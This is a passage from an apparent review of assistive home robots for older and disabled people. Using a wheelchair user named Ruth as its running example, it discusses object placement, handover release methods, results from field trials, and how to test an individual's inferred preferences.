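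The lower limit suited them much worse. In the IDeA Center's *Anthropometry of Wheeled Mobility* (2010), the final report on the same project, nobody could reach past the side of the wheelchair or scooter at heights of 30 to 40 cm. D'Souza and colleagues recommend raising the lower limit from 38 to 70 cm. Reaching over a deep obstruction was also hard. At about the 117 cm height that the standards allow, at most 31% of any group could reach 61 cm past the side.

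These percentages exclude the quarter of recruits who couldn't do the task at all, and a kettle weighs far more than the canister. D'Souza and colleagues advise against storage that makes people lift objects from above counter height, and suggest adjustable units and sliding shelves. Until a robot has estimated a person's reach, it could put objects between 70 cm and counter height, near the front edge.

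### Where should Ruth's kettle go?

Before Ruth used a wheelchair, she kept her kettle on a shelf 120 cm above the floor. Suppose her shoulder is now 100 cm above the floor. In the two-link model of her arm, her right hand can reach at most 117 cm above the floor, when the shelf is about 19 cm in front of her shoulder. If the shelf is 50 cm away, it can reach only about 103 cm. Her left hand could reach the kettle, but she needs both hands to lift it down safely.

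A robot that copies past arrangements puts the kettle back on the shelf. If all five earlier arrangements show it there, APOLLO's small model will probably have high confidence and won't query the language model, which has no information about Ruth's shoulder anyway. A test like PARSEC would count the placement as correct because it matches the record.

Ruth might ask a neighbor to take the kettle down from the shelf and then leave it on the counter. In *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a set of household tasks for robots, a written memory specifies where things belong, and the robot returns anything it finds elsewhere. Unless someone updated the memory, a robot working this way would put Ruth's kettle back on the shelf every time it tidied.

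A reach limit helps the robot only if it is right for the person. The shelf is 2 cm below the official maximum for an unobstructed reach, so the standards would allow it, but Ruth's own limit rules it out, along with the back of the counter and perhaps the lowest cupboard. To choose among the remaining places, the robot needs to know either her habits, such as where she keeps the tea, or what other people do. In both kitchen cases that Fashae and colleagues describe in detail, the participant put the kettle on the countertop.

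A robot could ask Ruth, "The kettle's shelf looks too high for you now. Shall I keep the kettle at the front of the counter?" Ruth might agree, or explain that only her sister makes tea and the kettle should stay where it is. Her answer could settle where the kettle goes for months, so asking once would bother her much less than asking at every delivery.

The hard part is getting the robot to ask at the right time. *Autonomous Planning Based on Spatial Concepts to Tidy Up Home Environments* (2020) describes a robot that asks only about objects with no settled place, and the full version of APRICOT asks when a person's preferences are ambiguous. Neither robot would have a reason to ask about the kettle, which has had one place for years. A robot should also ask when a long-standing habit conflicts with its information about what the person can reach.

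The kettle could also stay on the shelf if the robot fetched it whenever Ruth wanted tea. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) describes a method that uses a language model to predict which objects a person will need next from a timed log of where objects have moved. A robot using this method might bring the kettle down before she asked. But she couldn't make tea while the robot was broken, and relying on it to fetch medicine or a phone would be dangerous.

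### Homes with more than one person

Suppose Ruth lives with her brother, who can stand. He puts the kettle on the shelf, and she leaves it on the counter. A program that treats the household as one person will infer that either place is acceptable. The log in *Robots That Take Initiative* wouldn't help correct this mistake, because its entries give the time, the object, and where it was moved from and to, but not who moved it. Collin and Ayub leave households with several users to future work.

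Averaging the two preferences would also be a mistake, because using the counter is slightly less tidy for the brother, while using the shelf stops Ruth from making tea. For things they both use, the robot should first rule out any place that one of them can't reach. For personal belongings, it should usually follow the owner's wishes. *EgoAsk* (2026), a paper on people teaching robots about their possessions, includes ownership among the things a robot needs to know, because ownership limits what the robot may do with an object.

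Sometimes the robot must keep an object out of someone's reach. Fashae and colleagues cite advice from a children's hospital to keep medicines and cleaning products in locked or child-resistant cupboards at least 1.5 meters up. Of the power wheelchair users who could do the task in the IDeA Center's measurements, only 56% could reach sideways to between 1.5 and 1.6 meters. If Ruth's young nephew visits, a locked cupboard at a height she can reach would protect him and still let her get her medicine.

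### People who need things to stay where they were

Moving the kettle helps Ruth because she can see where it went, but someone who is blind may have to search for it by touch. In *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022), a paper about people with visual impairments and service robots, one participant described how delivery people leave packages "somewhere on my doorstep."

ContextSortLM's 59% accuracy would be a serious problem for a blind person. If the robot put away ten objects, about four would end up on a surface the person hadn't chosen. Even the other six could be hard to find, because PARSEC records only which surface an object goes on. Someone who knows the salt as the third jar from the left needs the robot to put it back in that position. The people who judged the programs' arrangements tolerated most variations, but they didn't have to find any of the objects afterward.

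A robot should be similarly cautious with people who have memory problems. Collin and Ayub note that some people keep things in view because they would otherwise forget them. If such a person leaves a pill box on the table, it may be a reminder, and a robot that puts it away in a cupboard could cause them to miss a dose.

For people who rely on fixed places, the robot should record where it found each object and put it back there. If that place has become unsafe or unreachable, the robot should ask before moving the object elsewhere, and then keep to the new place. It should also be able to tell the person where an object is when asked, since someone with a poor memory may keep looking in the old place for weeks. APOLLO's option to leave an object unplaced doesn't protect these people, because a real robot that has already picked the object up still has to put it down somewhere.

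## How do deliveries to older and disabled people fail?

A robot that knows what Ruth can reach and how she likes her mug can still fail to deliver it. It may never get to her chair, or it may drop the mug in her lap. Laboratory experiments mostly study the last few seconds of a delivery, but many deliveries in people's homes fail much earlier.

### Failures before the robot arrives

A European project built Hobbit, a wheeled robot with one arm and a touchscreen, to help older people stay in their own homes. *Enabling Long-term Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajones, 2023) reports on 2015 trials in Austria, Greece and Sweden in which people who lived alone each kept a Hobbit for three weeks. The project placed robots in 18 homes, and the main results cover 16 people aged 75 to 89. Thirteen of them had more than one impairment, and seven had severe difficulty moving.

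The robots were in use for a total of 268 days. The function for bringing an object failed completely on 164 of those days and worked only partly on the others. Bajones counts each partly working day as half a working day, which gives a reliability of 21% in the first part of the trials and 17% in the second.

Deliveries usually failed before the handover. People could teach the Hobbit robot an object by following steps on its screen, but it often failed to store what they had shown it, so it had nothing to search for later. The robot also had trouble moving around the homes. *What a Year of Trials with a Mobile Robot in User Homes* (Vincze and Bajones) describes 70 cm doorways that left the 56 cm robot only 7 cm on each side, and thresholds it could cross only on rubber ramps.

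Hobbit also often failed to detect when someone wanted it. Speech recognition failed most of the time for most people, and the robot usually didn't respond to their gestures, so they relied on the touchscreen and call buttons. The robots also started 555 emergency calls on their own, while users started 94, although no emergency happened in any home. Some of the false alarms happened during the fitness program, when Hobbit mistook an exercise for a call for help.

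People accepted navigation that worked 98% of the time, but not a robot that overlooked an object half the time. Some wondered whether they had done something wrong when Hobbit did not respond. Only one person ended a trial early. The robot had twice left its charging station for no apparent reason, and the person no longer felt safe. Even so, more than half of the users would have paid about as much for an arm as for the rest of the basic robot.

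### The moment of the offer

Once the robot reaches Ruth, it has to choose when to hold out the mug. If the robot offers it too early, she has to interrupt what she is doing, and if too late, she may have to hold up a weak arm while she waits.

*Understanding Preferred Robot Reaction Times for Human-Robot Handovers* (Leusmann, Felder and colleagues, 2025) reports a preferred reaction time of 3.38 seconds, but for handovers in the opposite direction, from person to robot. Twenty people aged 18 to 37, nearly all students, passed a one-liter bottle to a robot arm after a chime told them to begin. The arm started to move after one of five delays, which averaged between 2.4 and 6.0 seconds from the chime, and people rated whether it had moved too early or too late. A straight line fitted to the ratings crossed "right time" at 3.38 seconds.

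That figure includes the time people took to pick up the bottle, and the arm needed another 4.6 seconds to reach them. The fitted line explained only 28% of the variation in the ratings. The 3.38 seconds came from a different task, so it may not be the right time for a robot to wait before offering Ruth her tea.

Leusmann and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier one of 429 to 626 milliseconds for people taking objects from a robot, but the two figures measure different things. In the earlier experiment, reported in *Humans adjust their grip force when passing an object*, the robot's arm did not move, so the timing concerned how the robot's hand let go.

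Speed may also matter less to Ruth than to the people in these experiments. Leusmann and colleagues cite work by Koene and colleagues in which receivers cared more about when the robot arrived than about exactly where it stopped. According to *Methods of Generating Emotional Movements and Methods of Transmitting Behavioral Intentions*, those receivers were playing car mechanics at work. A mechanic can reach a few centimeters farther for a wrench, but the same distance may put the mug out of Ruth's reach.

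### Showing where the object will be

A person who misjudges where the robot's arm will stop may reach to the wrong place or wait for the arm to stop before reaching. The robot can help by looking at the spot where it will hold out the object. According to a summary by Leusmann and colleagues, Moon and colleagues found that humanlike gaze improved the timing and perceived quality of handovers. Ortenzi and colleagues also report in their review that people reached for objects faster when robots used gaze.

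Gaze is easy to miss, however, because people taking an object tend to watch the robot's hand. In *Deliberate Delays During Robot-to-Human Handovers Improve Compliance With Gaze Communication* (Admoni, Dragan and colleagues, 2014), the robot HERB handed colored blocks to 32 people, who sorted them into two boxes. As each person took hold of a block, HERB turned its head toward one of the boxes to suggest putting the block there. For half of the participants, it let go as its head began to turn; for the others, it held on about a second longer, until its head had finished turning. The delay made people more likely to notice the suggestion and to follow it, even when it went against the block's main color.

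But the delay gets attention by making the handover slightly wrong, which would be risky while Ruth is holding hot tea. She might think the gripper had stuck, pull harder and spill the tea when it opened. Of the 16 Hobbit users, seven had severe trouble seeing and six had severe trouble hearing, so a robot that signals with only gaze or only speech will not reach some of the people it is meant to help. It could say "I'm holding it by your right elbow" and look there as well.

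### A gripper in the way

*User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities* (Sørensen, Johannesen and colleagues, 2025) tested EVE, a wheeled humanoid robot, with nine wheelchair users aged 27 to 78. Eight had spinal cord injuries and one had muscular dystrophy. In a hospital room furnished as an apartment, the robot brought each person a drink the way they had said they needed it.

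One woman had chosen a wineglass because she could hold it by the stem. The robot put the glass on the table and filled it from a mug. If it had handed her the glass while gripping the stem, it would have covered the only part she could easily hold. Another participant, who could not move his arms, had the robot put a glass with a straw in a stand on his wheelchair. A third drank through a straw while the robot held the bottle. A robot that waited for either of these two people to take the drink by hand would never have completed the delivery.

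### How a robot decides to let go

Most robots time the release of an object by measuring force. A wrist sensor measures the object's weight while the robot carries it. When the person touches the object, the reading changes, and the robot opens its gripper once the change passes a threshold. But a firm grasp and an accidental bump can produce the same reading.

Li, Shao and Hsu (2026), in *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover*, compared two such thresholds with their own method. They blindfolded 12 participants so that sight could not make up for the robot's mistakes. Each participant took ten objects from a set of 30 under each rule.

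| Rule | The robot lets go when | Firm grasp at release | Usability (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force threshold | The person exerts more than 1 newton in any direction | 67.5% | 67.9 |
| Weight threshold | The person lifts with at least 80% of the object's weight, and at least 0.5 newtons | 65.0% | 56.5 |
| Active probing | The person's hand resists small movements both up and down | 97.5% | 63.5 |

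With the force threshold, the robot often dropped objects at the first touch. The weight threshold made light objects too easy to release and heavy ones too hard. A 20-gram toothbrush weighs about 0.2 newtons, so a light push from below was enough to release it. Ruth's 400-gram mug weighs about 3.9 newtons, and she would have to lift with 3.1 newtons before the robot let go. Some participants took a firm hold of a heavy object, waited for the robot to release it, and eventually gave up.

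Active probing works because a hand can push in only one direction unless it has closed around the object. The robot moves the object up and down by up to 2 cm and measures how the hand responds. A palm under a mug resists only when the mug moves down, while a closed hand resists movement in both directions. The robot lets go only when it is 99% confident that the person can support half the object's weight and push with 0.5 newtons in each direction.

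People gave the force threshold a slightly higher usability score than probing, although the threshold failed in about a third of trials. Some found probing slow. A dropped toothbrush matters little to a healthy person in a laboratory, but someone who cannot pick it up might gladly wait another second to avoid dropping it.

### Weak and trembling hands

A release threshold set on healthy hands measures how hard a person pulls, which doesn't show whether they can hold the object. In the study by Khanna and colleagues, the gripper released at a pull of 3 newtons, about the force needed to lift 300 grams. Someone who can support a mug from below with both hands may not be able to pull that hard. That robot also lets go automatically after ten seconds, which could be just as the person gives up and moves their hands away.

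A tremor makes the threshold even harder to choose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person pulls with an average force of 2 newtons, but the force swings between 0.5 and 3.5 newtons as their hand shakes. A robot with a threshold of 3 newtons may let go at the first peak, before their fingers have closed. If the designer averages the readings over a second to ignore such peaks, the result is 2 newtons and the robot never lets go. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 newtons would fix that, but then a brief but strong push could also open the gripper.

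Some people with impaired hands make unsteady contact with objects. *Effects of Hand Configuration on the Grasping, Holding, and Placement* describes people with weakness on one side of the body putting down an object fitted with force sensors. Those with poorer hand function did so less smoothly and sometimes touched or pushed the object by mistake. In *Older adults are impaired in the release of grip force*, Davidson, Learman and colleagues (2024) found that ten people aged 57 to 77 had less control than ten young adults when gradually relaxing their grip. Neither experiment involved a robot, so they give reason to expect trouble with robot deliveries but don't show how often it would happen.

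Probing might suit weak hands better than a pull threshold because it requires less force. But Li and colleagues did not set out to test it on people with weak hands, and a tremor could hide the small forces it must detect. Moving an open mug up and down by 2 cm could also spill the tea.

When people hand over an object, they loosen their grip as the receiver takes the weight, and keep a light hold even when they can feel almost no load, according to *Handover Control for Human-Robot and Robot-Robot Collaboration*. *A Multimodal Data Set of Human Handovers* (2023) found that most also release heavier objects more slowly. A robot that let go this way could tighten its grip again if the object began to slip. Healthy people complete the exchange in about half a second, according to *Data-driven Grip Force Variation in Robot-Human Handovers* (2023), but a person with a paralyzed hand may need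 much longer, so the robot should not copy people's usual pace.

The robot EVE held a bottle still until one man with paralysis had worked his hand around it, and let go when he said thank you. A hidden operator was controlling EVE and judged when to let go, so this doesn't show that a robot can time the release itself. Another man with paralysis received his glass in much the same way, but he had been unsure when the robot would release it. He wanted an agreement that it would let go when he said "ok."

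A spoken signal lets the person decide when the robot lets go, without having to pull. The signal can still come too early, as when blind participants told a different robot to open its gripper before they had hold of the object. The robot could therefore start loosening its grip when the person says "ok", and stop if it does not detect the weight moving to the person's hand.

### How people respond in newer trials

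EVE sometimes froze for a few seconds, and it dropped an object. The participants took this calmly, and three of them said they would accept mistakes as long as the robot corrected them. However, they were comfortable with technology and had met the robot only once, whereas the Hobbit users dealt with their robot's mistakes for three weeks.

There is less evidence on people with dementia. The Hobbit trials excluded anyone whose cognitive impairment would have kept them from using the robot, and Sørensen and colleagues had a similar rule. The New Hampshire couple with a Stretch 4, Brenda and Brian Marquis, are an exception, because Brian has a brain injury and dementia. A university laboratory runs the robot, which comes into their living room several times a day and asks questions such as "Do you want to exercise now?", according to AP's *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their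 home* (2026).

Brenda says she can now leave Brian long enough to go shopping, but the Taiwanese outlet Yam News (2026) points out that one household is not a study of effectiveness. The robot also mostly gives reminders, so the case provides little evidence about handovers. Asking first is sensible for deliveries too, but someone with a poor memory may say yes to a drink, forget, and be startled when it arrives. The robot would need to ask again before holding out the cup.

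### What the safety standards cover

ISO 13482 is the international safety standard that most closely fits Ruth's robot. The 2014 edition is for "personal care robots". DIN, the German standards body, lists the planned second edition under the broader title "service robots". In June 2026 the second edition was still a final draft awaiting approval, so the 2014 edition remained the published one. According to ISO, the new edition bases its requirements on the conditions under which people and robots touch, and does not cover industrial or medical uses.

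Designers can't just borrow the rules for factories, because the industrial standard, ISO 10218-1:2025, excludes healthcare robots. OEM Magazine reports that the 2025 revision also absorbed the separate specification for robots that work beside people, but those rules are for workplaces. An ISO working draft on requirements common to industrial and service robots notes that people of "any age or ability" may use service robots.

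ISO's summary of the new edition covers hazards but does not mention comfort or preference. A robot could move slowly, touch nobody and still hold every mug where Ruth cannot take it. Avoiding hazards can even make an object harder to take. Hot tea in someone's lap is a hazard, while a gripper that won't open is mostly a nuisance, so a designer who considers only hazards will make the gripper release only after a strong pull. That is safest for strong people, but it makes the robot useless to anyone who cannot pull that hard.

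### Recovering from a failed delivery

If Ruth isn't touching the mug, the robot can start by drawing its arm back slowly, so she can see the offer has ended. If she is touching it, the robot should first hold still and keep supporting the weight, because pulling back could drag her arm or spill the tea.

The robot can then try again, but it should change something, because the same approach may keep failing. In the trial of EL-E, a rule that didn't suit one man's body shape failed with him all nine times. For Ruth, the robot could bring the mug lower or closer, or wait until she has put down her newspaper. It should also leave the failure out of its record of her preferences until it knows the cause.

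If the second attempt fails, the robot can set the mug down within Ruth's reach and tell her where it is. Khanna and colleagues' robot instead handed an object to the person to finish the job when it could not put the object on a shelf or the object was too heavy for it to carry. That is a reasonable division of labor with healthy adults, but it would leave Ruth holding the full kettle.

The robot should also say what went wrong. Vincze and Bajones found that people understood failures if the robot reported them, and were generally willing to help. If the robot says "I can't tell whether you're holding it," Ruth may be able to fix the problem by moving her hand. The participants who met EVE also wanted the robot to confirm aloud that it had understood a request before leaving the room.

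Some failures need another person's help. A remote operator could take over the arm, which the EVE participants accepted for tasks the robot could not manage alone. Two of them objected to anyone looking into their homes unannounced, so the robot should make a sound or show a light when an operator connects. Yam News advises families to decide in advance who receives an alert and which problems a person must handle. The list of problems should be short, given Hobbit's 555 false alarms. For example, if Ruth's biscuit falls on the floor, the robot can offer to fetch another. But it should call her neighbor if she drops the only dose of a medicine she needs that evening and the robot cannot pick it up.

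## How can a preference that nobody has stated be tested?

Suppose that after a month of deliveries, the robot estimates that Ruth likes her mug held beside her right armrest, with the handle turned slightly toward her. She has never said so, and although she takes the mug there without complaint, she did the same when the robot held it elsewhere.

If the estimate is right, Ruth should choose the delivery the robot has learned over a reasonable alternative, even if she doesn't know which is which. The estimate should also predict choices the robot did not learn from, and it should still hold a few weeks later. Few of the experiments described so far checked any of this for a particular person.

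### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | How a delivery felt, and how strongly | People give polite scores, which bunch near the top |
| Forced choices | Which of two deliveries the person prefers | People have to pick one even if they notice no difference or dislike both |
| Posture and compensatory movement | Which joints moved, and whether the person leaned or stepped | The person may lean out of habit and not mind it |
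| Workload questionnaires | How much effort and frustration the person noticed | The person may not want the least possible effort |
| Coded video | Fumbles, regrips and spills that the person may not mention | The coder sees the movement but not the reason for it |
| Prediction of new choices | Whether the robot has learned a real pattern | The pattern may reflect a physical limit, not a preference |
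| Continued use | Whether the delivery still suits the person in daily life | The person may have no better option |

The most direct test of an inferred preference is whether it predicts what the person does, but a robot can score well without having learned much about that person. If Ruth takes 24 of 30 mugs with her left hand, a program that always predicts the left hand is right 80% of the time, so the robot has to do better than that. Even a perfect score wouldn't be evidence of a preference if she used her left hand because her right couldn't reach.

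Continued use of a robot may not show that it handles objects the way a person prefers, even though continuing takes effort. Only one Hobbit user ended a trial early, although the robot could not fetch anything on most days. People may keep a robot because they like its other functions, or because they promised the researchers they would keep it for three weeks.

### A minimum set of measures

Researchers choose their own measures, so their results are hard to compare. Ortenzi and colleagues propose that every handover experiment report at least the same six measures. The three objective ones are the success rate, the total handover time, and the time the receiver then takes to do a task with the object. The other three are fluency, trust in the robot, and "working alliance", which means roughly whether the person and the robot seem to be pursuing the same goals. These are measured with a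 questionnaire in which people rate their agreement with eight statements, such as "The robot accurately perceives what my goals are."

The set leaves out heart rate, skin conductance and other bodily signals because they require sensors on the person and are hard to standardize. Ortenzi and colleagues also want experiments to have the receiver do a task with the object after the handover. Very few of the experiments they reviewed included such a task, so most could not have detected that a mug was handed over in a way that made it easy to take but awkward to drink from.

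These measures would detect many bad deliveries, but they are a poor test of Ruth's preferences. None of the statements covers whether the object was in the right place or the right way round. The two times also depend on how fast she moves, so they are useful for comparing her handovers with each other but not with a student's. If she finishes a paragraph before reaching for the mug, the handover takes longer without being any worse.

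### Measuring fluency

Fluency is how well two partners' actions mesh. Researchers usually measure it by timing, with four quantities that they express as shares of the total time:

- human idle time, when the person is inactive;
- robot idle time, when the robot is inactive;
- concurrent activity, when both are active;
- functional delay, the gap between one partner finishing and the other starting, which is negative if they overlap.

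Suppose a delivery takes 20 seconds. The robot moves for the first 14 seconds and then holds still. Ruth starts reaching after 11 seconds and has the mug at 20 seconds. Human idle time is 55%, robot idle time is 30%, concurrent activity is 15% and functional delay is −15%.

It isn't clear that these numbers reflect what people experience. In earlier work, people who watched a simulated collaboration found it more fluent when the human was idle for longer and the functional delay was shorter. Robot idle time and concurrent activity made no significant difference. Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues repeated the test in *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions* (2023), using videos of a real person and a real robot sharing a workspace. Between 49 and 53 online participants judged each set of three videos on eight statements.

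Agreement with most of the statements did not differ between videos, and the earlier result for human idle time did not reappear. The clearest effect was that people agreed more strongly that the team "worked fluently together" when both partners were active for 49% of the time instead of 28%. The data were about 18 times as likely if the videos affected agreement with that statement as if they did not. Some of the other differences between videos may have been too small to notice. Human idle time, for example, varied only from 73% to 86%.

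For Ruth, the timing measures have a more basic problem, because they don't record what waiting is like. Five seconds with her hand in her lap and five seconds holding up a weak arm could both count as idle time. A researcher who uses these measures with her also has to record where her arm was.

### When the measures disagree

The eight ALS patients who tested EL-E rated their satisfaction 7 out of 7, although 22% of the handovers failed. HERB's users tended to prefer the learned configurations but had to step forward more often to take the objects. The ratings or preferences alone would not have revealed these problems with reach.

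Sometimes an improvement doesn't show up in the ratings. When Scheidemann and colleagues compared GENESIS-Handover with an older method, participants' ratings of safety and comfort, timing, predictability and the suitability of the grip did not differ significantly. The researchers also sorted videos of the handovers into four categories without knowing which method the robot had used. A handover was "perfect" if the person could use the object at once, a small adjustment if they had to shift it within the hand, and a big adjustment if they needed a new grip or a noticeable arm movement. Anything worse, such as a drop or a two-handed regrasp, was a failure. The new method produced more than twice as many perfect handovers as the older one. Healthy people may regrip a hammer so easily that doing so doesn't affect their ratings.

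Simulated success can also be a poor guide to success with people, as ContactHandover's results showed in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues.

In their review *Physically Assistive Robots*, Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak (2024) ask researchers to justify any objective measure by showing that it matches what users want. They note that researchers often assume this match, and that some earlier studies found it to be false. For a handover, it is best to decide in advance what each measure is for. Ruth's observed movement should determine whether she can take the mug safely, and her choices should determine which of the safe deliveries she gets.

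### Do people notice when a robot follows their preferences?

A robot can follow a preference so subtly that the person can't tell. Canal, Torras and Alenyà (2021) tested this with stated preferences in *Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?*. Thirty healthy adults aged 20 to 39 had robot arms bring a spoon to their mouths, put a shoe on their foot and help them into a sleeved garment. Before each task, they chose how fast the robot should move and how often it should speak. They also chose how close the spoon should come in the feeding task, and said how far they could move their foot or arm in the other two. They were allowed to pretend they had an injury.

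The robot did each of three tasks twice. In two of the tasks, one run used the person's choices and the other used deliberately different settings. In the remaining task, neither run used the person's choices. Afterward, people said which run had used their preferences, or that they weren't sure.

Participants were right in 72% of the 90 cases, compared with about 33% for random guessing. The percentages in the paper imply that they identified the right run in 47 of the 60 pairs that contained one (78%). But in 12 of the 30 pairs where neither run used their preferences (40%), they named one anyway. Some later explained that they had assumed one run must have used their preferences, although they had not noticed much difference and the researchers had warned them that the preferences might not appear at all.

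The 78% probably overstates how easily people would notice an inferred preference. Someone who has asked for silence can check for it by listening, but Ruth has no stated preference about the angle of a handle to check against. The robot would also usually be choosing between similar deliveries rather than deliberately different ones.

The study also reports that using people's preferences made the tasks more pleasant, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. After each pair of runs, people rated their agreement with the statement that the interaction was more pleasant when the robot was using their preferences. The average was 4.02 out of 5 when one run had used them and 3.27 when neither had. When neither had, the statement didn't apply, and people tended to give a low or middle score to show they were neutral. The gap therefore partly measures whether people noticed a difference between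 the runs. It would be better to have people rate each run separately, before anyone mentioned preferences.

A test of Ruth's preferences should include some pairs of identical deliveries. If she often reports a clear preference between two identical mug deliveries, her answers about different ones should carry less weight.

### How two and a half hours can change an opinion

People's views of robots also change as they get to know one. Beer, Prakash and colleagues (2017), in *Older users’ acceptance of an assistive robot*, gave 12 people aged 68 to 79 the same questionnaires before and after a session with a PR2 robot. They appear to be the same 12 people who discussed how a PR2 should hand them a medicine bottle. During the session of about two and a half hours, the robot delivered the bottle, cleared objects from a table, and learned to turn off a light after first failing.

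Answers to eight of the 12 questions about usefulness and ease of use became significantly more positive, generally moving from "slightly likely" to "quite likely". People also became significantly more open to a robot's help with 18 of 58 household tasks. Chance alone would be expected to produce about three significant results in 58 comparisons, so this shift was probably real. Yet the participants told an interviewer at the end that their opinions had not changed much.

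Beer and colleagues suggest that the interview question was too general, while the questionnaires gave people specific things to consider. Another possibility is that people don't notice their views shifting. Either way, asking Ruth whether she has changed her mind is a poor substitute for asking her the same specific question twice.

The study had no comparison group that filled in the questionnaires twice without meeting the robot, and the researchers acknowledge that novelty may have affected the answers. They did take a useful precaution against polite answers by telling participants that the interviewers had not designed the robot and by keeping the programmers out of the room.

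If one afternoon can change people's answers this much, a preference that Ruth states before her first delivery may not last long. Her reaction on the first day also may not predict what she wants in the third month.

### Who takes part in the experiments

Nanavati and colleagues reviewed 87 papers on mobile robots and robot arms for people with disabilities, all of which included a user study. Half of the papers had no disabled participants. Only 14 papers included an early study of what users need, and nearly all of those studies involved people with disabilities. Most of the final evaluations of whether a robot worked involved only people without disabilities. Some papers described these evaluations as preliminary, but the reviewers found only a few follow-ups with disabled participants.

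Canal and colleagues defend their choice of healthy participants by arguing that the robots aren't ready for the people who need them, that an experiment in a care home could cause stress and raise false hopes, and that participants had to understand the purpose of the test. These are good reasons not to start with people who have dementia, but weaker reasons to leave out everyone with a disability. Eight people with ALS had tested EL-E more than a decade earlier, and Ruth's stiff shoulder wouldn't keep her from understanding the test.

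Students are reasonable participants for testing whether a gripper drops things, but not for testing how much a long reach matters, because they can stretch, step or regrip with almost no effort.

Braces and elastic bands bring the experiment closer to Ruth's situation by limiting how a healthy person can move. If the person's elbow is locked, a researcher can check whether the robot finds a place they can still reach, as Lagomarsino and Tassi did. But a brace doesn't reproduce pain, weakness or fatigue, so the healthy person may find the task easier than a patient would. They may also find it harder, because they haven't had years to work out other ways of doing things. A researcher can't correct for these opposing errors without testing patients.

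Nanavati and colleagues say such simulations can help test a robot quickly but should always be followed by tests with the people the robot is for. They quote a warning that half an hour in a blindfold "can't give you the full experience" of decades with a visual impairment.

Someone watching a video can judge whether a delivery looks safe or polite, but not how heavy the mug is or whether reaching for it hurts. This limits what Ardón and colleagues' animated clips can show. Pictures may even mislead people, as they may have done when respondents to HERB's picture survey favored high positions.

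Nanavati and colleagues recommend remote and video studies because they can reach people who can't travel to a laboratory. Researchers may learn more about what wheelchair users want by showing a video to 20 of them than by testing a real robot with 20 students. They could use the video to narrow down the options, then bring a robot to a few of the same wheelchair users' homes to see whether their choices change.

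### What small numbers can show

Even with the right participants, small experiments leave a lot of uncertainty. Four of the eight ALS patients found the handover more comfortable, but the true share among such patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 84% (95% confidence interval).

A larger group narrows the range, but only a lopsided result can rule out an even split. With 25 students, as in Phan and Cosgun's study, at least 18 have to choose the same method for p to fall below .05. If 17 (68%) choose it, p is .11.

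In a group of 12, at least 10 people must give the same answer for the result to be significant at the .05 level. In Scheidemann and colleagues' study, eight of the 12 participants preferred the new method (p = .39), which is weak evidence of a general preference. Ten thought the new method understood the task better (p = .04).

Researchers often try to get more from a small group by having each person choose several times. But the 50 answers about HERB came from only ten people, so they aren't 50 independent observations. A standard approximation for the equivalent number of independent answers is

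N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where N is the total number of answers, m is the number from each person, and ρ measures how alike one person's answers are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's answers) to 1 (identical). The experiment did not report ρ. If it was 0.3, the 50 answers were worth about 23 independent ones. The 64% who found the learned configurations more natural would then give a p of about .18 instead of .05. If ρ was 1, there were really only ten answers.

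But more participants wouldn't show what Ruth wants. Although all of Phan and Cosgun's students preferred to have the object placed on the table when they were busy, Ruth might still want the mug handed to her while she reads. To test her preferences, a researcher needs many choices from her.

### A ten-week test for one person

Nanavati and colleagues point out that statisticians have well-developed methods for studies of a single person, which could make small home trials more rigorous. For Ruth, such a study could compare the delivery the robot has learned with a sensible standard one, such as holding the mug low in front of her with the handle on the right. Her therapist would first check that both are safe.

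1. Before the robot arrives, the therapist measures how far Ruth can raise her right arm, and repeats the measurement a few days later. Ruth also wears a motion sensor on each wrist for a week.
2. In week 1, Ruth practices with the robot. These deliveries don't count, because she is still learning when it will let go.
3. In weeks 2 and 3, the robot makes four ordinary deliveries a day and learns from all 56. It varies the mug's position and angle, but only among places she can reach comfortably.
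4. In week 4, the researcher stops the robot from learning. Before each of the next 28 deliveries, the robot records a prediction of which hand Ruth will use and whether she will turn the mug.
5. In weeks 5 and 6, Ruth compares the two deliveries in 20 pairs, two a day for ten days. The robot uses a light mug with a lid and makes the two deliveries in random order. Ruth says which she would like again, and the robot brings her next tea that way. Six more pairs consist of two identical deliveries.
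6. In weeks 7 and 8, Ruth uses the robot as she likes. She can ask for the learned delivery, the standard one or the table, and the robot keeps a record of what she asks for.
7. In weeks 9 and 10, she repeats the comparisons. The therapist measures her arm again at the end and after six months, and she wears the wrist sensors for another week each time.

Ruth can see where the mug is in each delivery, but she shouldn't be told which delivery the robot has learned. The person who asks for her choice shouldn't know either, and shouldn't have built the robot. Someone who doesn't know which delivery is which should also count how often she leans, regrips or spills in the videos. Letting her choice determine how her tea arrives gives her a reason to answer honestly.

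The researcher should set the standard for success before the first comparison. If Ruth chooses the learned delivery in at least 15 of the 20 pairs, p is .04. If she prefers it 80% of the time, she has about an 80% chance of reaching 15. If she prefers it only 70% of the time, the chance is about 42%, so after a score of 13 or 14 the researcher should run more comparisons rather than conclude that she doesn't care. Spreading the pairs over ten days limits how much one sore morning can affect the result.

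The week 4 predictions should be more accurate than a rule that always predicts her most common choice from the previous two weeks. If they aren't, but she still chooses the learned delivery in the comparisons, the robot has found a place she likes without learning much about how she takes things. It can keep using that place, but it shouldn't extend the estimate to other objects.

A change in Ruth's choices between the two rounds of comparisons is harder to interpret. She may have become used to the robot, or her shoulder may have changed. The therapist's measurements help show which, and if her reach has changed, the robot should estimate it again before relearning her preferences.

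The six-month check is needed because a delivery that Ruth likes could give her shoulder too little exercise. Suppose she could raise her arm 40 and 42 degrees in the first two measurements, but only 30 degrees after six months. The drop is larger than the difference between the first two measurements, but it doesn't prove that the robot caused the change, because her shoulder might have stiffened anyway. The therapist should look for other causes and show Ruth the result. Ruth could then decide whether to take light objects from farther away for a month and then be measured again, or to keep having her mug delivered beside the armrest.
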